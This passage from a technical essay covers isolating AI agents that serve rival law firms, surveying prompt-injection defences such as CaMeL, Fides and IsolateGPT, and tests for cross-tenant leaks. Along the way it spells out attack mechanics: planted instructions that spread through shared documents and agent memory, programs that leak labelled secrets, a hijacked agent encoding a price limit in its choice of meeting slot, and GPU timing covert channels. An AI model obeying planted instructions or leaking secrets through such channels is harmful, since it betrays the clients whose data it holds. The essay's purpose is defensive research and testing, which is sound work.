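4. The email spoke fills in the request. The hub shows it to the lawyer and, if the lawyer agrees, passes it to the drive spoke.
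5. The drive spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns it through the hub, again with the lawyer's consent.

Ordinary programs send and receive the messages, so a model never communicates directly with another spoke. If a request doesn't fit the hub's original plan, the hub adds a warning to the permission dialog.

Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded on a version without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning, and the user had to refuse permission to stop them. Isolation didn't reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, and it added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of requests.

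IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent attacks within one application, so a malicious email can still take over the email spoke. Its format checks also have limits. The researchers suggest that spokes might approve dates, numbers and web addresses without asking the user, but a web address can contain stolen text, as the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app showed.

### Labels on individual values

CaMeL and Fides label each value separately and keep restricted values out of the planning model's context. Both use a planning model that can call tools but doesn't read untrusted text directly, and a *quarantined* model that reads that text but has no tools.

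Suppose a lawyer asks the agent to find the meeting date in the target's latest letter and email it to the client. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, explains the tags and checks that CaMeL would use:

1. The planning model reads the lawyer's request and writes a Python program that fetches the letter, extracts a date and emails it to the client.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags the letter with its source and its permitted readers.
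3. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns a date, which inherits the letter's tags.
4. Before the email tool runs, a policy function inspects the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the letter might produce a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program.

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the current context, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the planning model can have the quarantined model read them and answer a question, with the answer restricted to a fixed form such as yes or no. A policy may then let the planning model read the answer and continue,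 because a one-bit answer leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against Fides with its policy checks on. Averaged over the benchmark's four areas, Fides completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% when using one label per session and 84% with no checks. With o1, a stronger model, Fides's advantage over using one label per session grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

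Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs with each of two models. With the policies off, it completed 32 with one model and 34 with the other. Some of this loss is unavoidable under strict rules, because a user may ask the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the rules forbid an untrusted document from determining a payment.

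Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well the labels themselves work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL and its own agent both resisted all 105 attacks in an AgentDojo test even with policy enforcement turned off. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests needed an action that the user's task would never include. An agent that writes its plan before reading untrusted text resists nearly all of these attacks without checking a label.

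### Where labels get lost

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In one, the information escapes through a step that the program doesn't take. Applied to the takeover, a leaking program could work like this:

1. Set two public flags, *A* and *B*, to true.
2. If the client's limit is above £40, set *A* to false.
3. If *A* is still true, set *B* to false.
4. If *B* is still true, send an email.

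When the limit is above £40, the interpreter marks *A* as secret in step 2. Step 3 then changes nothing, so *B* keeps its public label and the interpreter allows the email. When the limit is £40 or less, *B* becomes false and no email goes out, so anyone who watches for the email learns whether the limit is above £40.

A second leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

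Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language that tracks labels throughout the agent, including its retries. They used a proof assistant to prove that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, although whether a program finishes can still leak information.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A database agent fetched job applicants' details, including a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put a summary of these details into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted text as an instruction and emailed the details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own plan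 correctly.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of labelled values that the receiving planner can't read. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. In a separate test of work shared between agents, CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These tests used no secrecy policies, so they measured resistance to hijacking rather than how well the agents kept secrets.

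Multi-CaMeL assumes that one operator runs all the agents, so the two law firms can't simply accept each other's labels. The target's agent should treat the offer as untrusted data when it arrives, whatever label the bidder's agent attached.

### Checking authorization before the model reads

Labels can also control what enters a prompt. Suppose the bidder's agent joins a group chat that includes the target's lawyers. In the design that Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes, each stored fact carries an *audience*, the people present when the agent recorded it. The fact may enter the prompt only if

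*current viewers ⊆ audience*.

Software takes the list of viewers from the chat service and, if the list is unclear, admits only public facts to the prompt. The £42 limit never enters the group chat's prompt, so no question asked there can extract it from the model. Liu's rule covers everyone who will see the answer, whereas a scope filter in a memory store often checks only the user who is asking. A partner can therefore discuss the limit with the agent in private without exposing it in the group.

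The rule is sometimes stricter than it needs to be. If two colleagues each learned the meeting date in a separate private chat, the agent can't mention it when both are present. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered a prompt. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from how the rule works, so the test mainly checks the implementation.

A provider could instead let the model read the secret and rely on that model, or a second one, to withhold it. This is weaker because the attacker's text can influence the decision. *AgentKernel* points out that one successful injection can compromise both a check inside the model's context and the action that check was supposed to guard. Bhattarai and Vu extend the argument to a separate "guardian" model that reads the same mixture of instructions and data.

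*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reduces this exposure with a checker, a separate model call that receives only the protected records and the proposed output. The checker approves the output only if it is unrelated to those records. The attacker's messages don't reach the checker directly, but the attacker can still try to shape the output so that the checker misjudges it.

Detectors also work poorly against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites its attacks until they get past the defence in use. CaMeL and a system called ROPE resisted these attacks best, because they restrict where a tool's arguments may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

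### Instructions that travel in shared documents

Private memory doesn't isolate assistants whose users exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in 36 simulated workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people. Every person had an assistant with its own files and memory, and the assistants couldn't message each other. The researchers planted instructions in one document, which spread as follows:

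1. An assistant reads the document and saves two things in its memory: the attacker's goal, such as promoting a product, and an instruction to send every new document through a certain web service.
2. Later, its user asks for an unrelated document. The assistant includes the goal in its draft and sends the draft to the service, which the attacker runs.
3. The service inserts a fresh copy of the planted text and returns the document.
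4. A colleague's assistant reads the document, and the cycle repeats.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a fourth assistant in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted documents, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna. One document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Clearing one assistant's memory doesn't end the attack, because the documents still circulate. The attack was more expensive to develop against stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 development jobs to find instructions that worked on Luna, and they stopped after 571 on Grok 4.6 because of the cost.

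The study didn't test labels, but they could have stopped this attack. A secrecy check would have blocked the upload because the attacker's service isn't a permitted reader of a private draft. Without the service, each assistant has to reproduce the instructions from memory, and paraphrasing tends to degrade them.

Integrity labels could have taken effect earlier if they had stayed attached to what the assistant saved. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, keeps them attached by storing results with their labels and giving later planning steps only a description of each result. In their tests, 0.2% of attacks that spanned several requests succeeded. But enforcing the labels cut the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many tasks require an agent to act on outside data.

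Labels wouldn't have stopped every copy of the planted text. An assistant may quote a malicious passage in a report that its reader is allowed to see. The next assistant can then treat the passage as an instruction again if the file loses its label on the way, or if that assistant trusts everything other assistants send. Secrecy labels don't help, because the planted text isn't secret. Liu's audience rule limits who can receive a poisoned memory, but the memory can still mislead people within that audience. An attacker who wants to promote a product, for example, may need only a biased sentence in a permitted document, without any forbidden action.

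### Releasing a secret on purpose

*Declassification* is the deliberate release of secret data, such as an offer price that a bidder decides to reveal. *Endorsement* is the decision to treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires a policy to authorize each exception and software to keep enforcing its limits while the agent runs.

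The person who approves a release needs authority over every restriction it removes. A partner might approve, on the client's behalf, a letter that discloses the offer price. If the letter also draws on a co-investor's confidential figures, the co-investor has to agree too. The approval should cover the exact text and recipients, so that the agent can't change either afterwards.

Untrusted input must not influence the decision to release information. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent request approval when a busy partner is likely to click "yes". Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, which is a reason to reserve them for real exceptions.

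Garby and colleagues let the planning model approve some endorsements itself, but only before it has read any outside data. With one model, this raised completed banking runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file. Asking the user to confirm the payee and amount would be safer than endorsing the whole file.

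Even an approved message can carry more than its approver intended. If a hijacked agent can choose freely among *n* acceptable messages, its choice can carry

*log₂ n* bits.

An agent that proposes one of 64 meeting slots can send six bits through its choice, enough to encode any whole-pound limit from £1 to £64. A partner who reads the proposal sees only an ordinary time and date. Even one bit may do serious harm, as Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic senders implies.

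Fides can restrict the form of an answer so that a policy can treat a yes or no differently from free text. But several small answers can together reveal a secret. If the target's agent may ask whether the bidder would pay a given price, six truthful answers are enough to find the bidder's limit among 64 possibilities. The provider should therefore cap the total information released about each secret, across all sessions and messages. The order and timing of the agent's actions can also reveal information, which Fides's guarantee doesn't cover.

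The provider can reduce these channels by taking unnecessary choices away from the agent. Ordinary software could book the first slot that is free in both firms' calendars, put the approved price into a standard letter and send it at a fixed time. The agent can still help the partner decide what to offer, but it no longer controls any detail of the message that could encode the limit.

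## Testing whether the isolation holds

A provider still needs evidence that these boundaries work, because a programmer may have left a filter out of one route or an operator may have switched on a shared cache by mistake. The provider can look for such errors by attacking its own service from two test accounts, one set up like the bidder's firm and the other like the target's. The test secrets should belong to invented clients, so that a leak harms nobody.

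### Planting a marker

The simplest test plants unique text in one account and searches for it from the other. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, used such markers to test software that runs language models on a user's own computer. For the two firms, the procedure would be:

1. Generate a new random identifier for each request and record which request will carry it. The researchers' identifiers had 122 random bits, so an accidental match was practically impossible.
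2. Confirm that the identifier doesn't already appear anywhere the test will look.
3. Use the bidder's account normally, with a different identifier in each prompt, note, file and tool request.
4. Search for the identifiers from the target's account, through every interface it can reach. These include the model's answers, memory search, lookup by item number, tool results, package services, error messages and bills.
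5. Search for something the target's account is allowed to find. If that search fails too, the empty results in step 4 mean little.

Step 4 has to cover more than the model's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the llama.cpp server, which can save a conversation's state and restore it later if the operator enables this. One client, using its own valid key, asked for another client's saved state and got it in all 200 trials. The researchers then had the model continue the stolen conversation and checked whether it repeated the secret. Gemma and Qwen models did so every time, but Phi-4 did so in only one of 50 trials, so a tester who read only Phi-4's answers could easily have missed the flaw.

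The provider can also search places that tenants can't reach, such as the server's memory, to learn what an intruder would find. After 12 clients had used one server process in turn, its memory still held prompts from 11 of them. A patch that wiped some of the leftover data removed 69% of the recoverable text, but prompts from the same 11 clients remained. The number of exposed clients is therefore a better measure of success than the amount of text removed.

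A random identifier is easy to search for, but an agent may drop it when summarising a note. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits methods for keeping examples in a prompt private, also uses rare-token strings and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west." A false statement can still be recognisable after a model rewords it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, checked 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 leaked private information, including 12 that exact matching had missed. The provider could plant a random code together with an invented fact, such as a client's plan to move its head office to Orkney, and have a person read any output that mentions either.

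### Changing only the secret

A marker can't reveal information that leaks through a delay or a refused request. To detect such leaks, the provider can use the two-run test for noninterference, changing only the secret in the bidder's account between runs.

Both runs should start from the same saved state, with the same requests from the target's account and, where possible, the same random seeds. The tester records the text of every reply, its time to first token, the gaps between tokens, the order in which replies arrive, any errors, and the remaining quotas. The tester can start by comparing a run in which a bidder's agent is idle with one in which it is working on a large document, because a big difference is easiest to detect. If that reveals a channel, the tester can compare two documents of equal length to learn whether the channel also depends on their content.

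Some pairs should leave the secret unchanged, to measure how much the service varies by itself. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, pair each attack on an agent with a harmless control and calculate

*advantage = violation rate under attack − violation rate in the control*.

They also record whether the forbidden text was still in the prompt when the model received it. This distinguishes defences that remove the text from those that only make the model less likely to repeat it.

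Timing tests need their runs in random order, because computers speed up and slow down over several minutes. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) randomized the order of their runs in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. They tested two tenants that each had a whole GPU, with both GPUs using the same part of the host computer's memory system. One tenant timed reads of its own data, which slowed down when the other tenant's GPU wrote to many different pages of the host's memory.

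The researchers then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Heavy computation on the victim's GPU and a flood of requests to the driver each had almost no effect on the signal. The signal disappeared when they disabled the unit that translates the GPUs' memory addresses, and returned when they re-enabled it. On another server, the victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same memory controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. A provider that gives rival firms separate GPUs should therefore give them separate memory controllers too. It can check any such fix the same way, by briefly removing it in a test system and confirming that the leak returns.

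### Load, restarts and deletion

A service that passes these tests while quiet may fail them when busy. Load weakened the prompt-cache signal in Bakar's measurements, but it strengthened the signal between GPUs. Song, Cao and colleagues detected none of the victim's 30 periods of activity on an otherwise idle machine, but all 30 after they put the shared memory under load. An attacker can create such load deliberately, so the provider has to test with and without it.

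The result also depends on the workload. The channel revealed activity when a model kept part of its weights in the host's memory and moved data steadily, but the researchers detected nothing from a vLLM server that moved its cache in short bursts. A provider should therefore test with its own software and realistic requests, and test again when either changes.

Restarting each component shows which copies remain afterward. Ibrahim and colleagues found that once the server process ended, the markers were no longer in the memory regions they examined, although this doesn't prove that the computer had wiped the physical memory. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, had also written prompts to a log file, where they stayed readable for days. After the researchers turned off the setting that caused this and restarted the program, they found no markers in new files.

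After deleting a secret, the tester should look for it in every form the agent may have kept. *MemLeak* (2026) tested agents whose memory holds images as well as text. After a fact was withdrawn from one part of the memory, the agents could still recover it from a retained image in 48.7% of cases, which the paper reports as a lower bound.

The tester also has to wait for background jobs to finish. An early version of Margalit and colleagues' test suggested that MemClaw never marked contradictory facts as outdated, partly because the test checked before the service's background job had run. A leak test can also check too early. If a nightly job writes summaries, a search in the afternoon won't find a secret that the job copies into the wrong summary at midnight.

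### What a clean result allows

One confirmed leak is enough to fail a test, but a run without leaks only limits how often they happen. If each trial leaks with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials all coming back clean is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

To find a 95% limit, we look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The answer is close to *3/n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. The Wilson interval, which Margalit and colleagues used, is slightly more cautious. With no leaks, its upper end is

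*z² / (n + z²)*, where *z* = 1.96.

| Clean trials | Limit from the rule of three | Limit from the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 80 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% |

The first row applies to the 36 lookups that MemClaw correctly refused after its repair. They are good evidence that the developers fixed the fault, which had a known cause in the code, but on their own they are consistent with a leak rate of nearly one lookup in ten. Lowering the upper limit on the leak rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak, or about 3,800 by the Wilson formula. Even that may not be enough, because at a rate of 0.1% a service that handles a million such requests a day could leak 1,000 of them.

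These limits also hold only if the trials resemble later use. Song, Cao and colleagues sent 512 bits between GPUs without an error, which puts the error rate below about 0.6%. Three new transmissions at the same speed then had error rates of 1–2%. The 0.6% limit was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the conditions of the first run. Similarly, 3,000 repetitions of one memory search don't test the export function, so the provider should divide its trials among different routes, loads and times of day.

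### How well an attacker can tell two cases apart

A timing test produces two overlapping sets of delays, one for each secret. Testers often summarise the difference between them with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the bidder's agent busy has a longer delay than a randomly chosen run with it idle, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 means that guessing the slower run is the busy one is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every busy run was slower than every idle one. A score well below 0.5 also indicates a leak, because the attacker can reverse the guess.

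The AUC should be reported with a confidence interval. In an early test with 24 pairs of measurements, Song, Cao and colleagues got an AUC of 0.955 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.00) when both tenants used the same memory controller, and 0.551 (0.40 to 0.70) when they used separate ones. The second interval includes 0.5, which is chance level, so the result doesn't show a leak, but it also doesn't rule out an AUC of 0.70, which would be useful to an attacker who could repeat the measurement. The later test that found a difference of only 0.3 nanoseconds is much better evidence that separate controllers work.

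A perfect laboratory score may overstate the danger, because the tester knows when the victim was active. Song, Cao and colleagues scored 1.000 with an artificial victim and known timings. They then tried to estimate the length of a real model's answers, so the attacker had to work out when each answer began and ended. With the three larger models, this succeeded for six of nine new victim processes. It failed when requests were a second or less apart, because the attacker couldn't separate them.

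Other channels still work outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguished cached from uncached prompts on a llama.cpp server with an AUC of 1.000 for all four models they tested, even over a real internet connection. In simulations, the AUC didn't fall until random network delays were much larger than those of an ordinary broadband connection.

When the secret can take more than two values, mutual information is more suitable than AUC. The tester can estimate the effect of noise by shuffling the measurements, as Ge and colleagues did for seL4.

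### How much a channel can carry

If the test finds a channel, the provider needs to know how much a willing sender could transmit. Speed alone is misleading, because sending faster usually causes more errors. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) measured this trade-off on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. *Channel capacity* combines the two numbers into the highest rate at which a sender could transmit reliably with ideal error correction. For a channel that sends *R* bits per second and flips each one with probability *p*, the capacity is

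*C = R(1 − H(p))*, where *H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*.

*H(p)* is the share of each bit lost to uncertainty about errors. It is 0 for a perfect channel and 1 when half the bits are wrong, since the receiver then learns nothing.

The page-counter channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found between MIG instances sends 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. *H(0.015)* is about 0.112, so the capacity is 8,500 × 0.888, or roughly 7,500 bits per second. At 16 bits per token, a 2,000-token text takes 32,000 bits, which a cooperating sender could transmit in just over four seconds. (Models with more than 65,536 possible tokens need slightly more bits for each.) The same calculation for other settings gives:

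| Channel | Bits sent per second | Errors | Capacity in bits per second | Time for a 2,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU page counters, one set | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 | 4 seconds |
| GPU page counters, two sets | 15,500 | 5% | 11,100 | 3 seconds |
| Host memory between GPUs | 50 | 0.5% | 48 | 11 minutes |
| Host memory between GPUs | 100 | 9% | 56 | 9 minutes |

Doubling the speed of the host-memory channel adds only 8 bits per second to its capacity, because errors offset most of the gain. The capacity formula assumes that errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally. It also covers only one way of using the channel. A cleverer sender might transmit more data per second, so the provider should treat a measured capacity as a minimum.

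An unwitting victim leaks far less useful information through the same channel, because it produces only the traffic its work requires. Whether the bidder's agent writes "£42" or "£43" in an otherwise identical letter, the memory traffic may be exactly the same, in which case no attacker can recover the price from it.

Song, Cao and colleagues' cooperating sender reached 20 bits per second, fast enough to transmit a 256-bit encryption key in about 13 seconds, plus a little time for error correction. Without a cooperating sender, they could estimate the length of a model's answer and sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request. They could detect refusals only from models that refuse briefly. Mistral-7B answered nearly all the forbidden questions at full length, so they could learn nothing about refusals from its timing.

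A provider that worries only about neighbours snooping may therefore accept a channel that reveals little more than answer lengths. If a planted instruction could make the bidder's agent deliberately send information through the channel, the provider should assess the channel at its full capacity.

### What agent benchmarks miss

Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these tests. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise agent security benchmarks that reset the agent's context between tasks. These benchmarks can't detect leaks between sessions, because nothing from one session remains when the next begins.

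One example is a legal research agent that helps a lawyer on Monday with a brief involving a witness's sealed identity. On Friday it helps a different lawyer on another case and mentions the witness's identity while answering a question about precedent. Someone who reads only Friday's session sees a helpful answer. To recognise the leak, the tester has to know where the agent learned the identity and who was allowed to receive it, which a record of planted markers provides.

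Some newer evaluations do carry state from one session to the next. *ZoneClaw* (2026) has an agent read an attacker's content during an ordinary task, then starts a new session with the same files but no conversation history and checks what the agent does. It ran each combination of scenario and setting 15 times, enough to reveal a frequent failure. But 15 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 20% by the Wilson formula.

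A benchmark can also miss leaks by checking only the final answer. Huang and colleagues measured what an attacker could recover from an agent's answers, the details in its tool requests, and the tool results it repeated. In every trial, their two agents with long-term memory revealed all the private records they had retrieved. A system that searched a small set of documents revealed at least some of what it retrieved in 80–98% of trials, depending on the model, but revealed all of it in at most 21%. A benchmark that counted only complete copies would have made this system look fairly safe.

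Leak rates also varied by channel. With MiniMax-M2.5, private data escaped through tool requests in 28% of trials and through repeated tool results in 37%. When the researchers removed the attacker's requests for private data from the prompts, the rates fell below 7% for every model they tested. Monitoring ordinary use would therefore have missed most of these leaks, so the provider's tests have to include deliberate attacks.

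### What a proof adds and what official rules require

Tests can miss a channel because the tester didn't think of the right signal or because the leak needs a rare sequence of events. A proof covers every sequence its model allows, but it depends on assumptions about the real system, as the proofs of time protection do. Tests can help check those assumptions, for example that an instruction clears everything it should and that the padding is long enough. A provider can realistically hope for proofs of small components, such as a kernel or a permission check, but will have to test the rest of the service.

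Official standards require less than this. The main US catalogue of security controls is Special Publication 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must select controls from it, and private customers can write them into contracts. Control SC-4 requires an organisation to "prevent unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". According to myctrl.tools, SC-4 is in the standard sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a moderate or high impact.

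The official guidance narrows that wording, which seems to cover every channel between the two law firms. CSF Tools' *SC-4* page reproduces the guidance, which covers information, even in encrypted form, that one user leaves in a shared resource and a later user could obtain. It excludes covert channels, including timing channels. A provider could therefore meet SC-4 by clearing GPU memory and sandboxes between tenants, without measuring whether one tenant's prompts speed up another's.

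Timing channels fall under a separate control, SC-31, which requires an organisation to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. None of the standard sets of controls includes it, according to CSF Tools' *SC-31* page, so an organisation must choose to add it. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists optional additions, including testing which channels an attacker could exploit, reducing their bandwidth to a set limit and measuring that bandwidth in the working system. A law firm that shares a service with its opponents would need to ask for SC-31 and these additions by name. It would also need to ask for the test results as well as the certificate.
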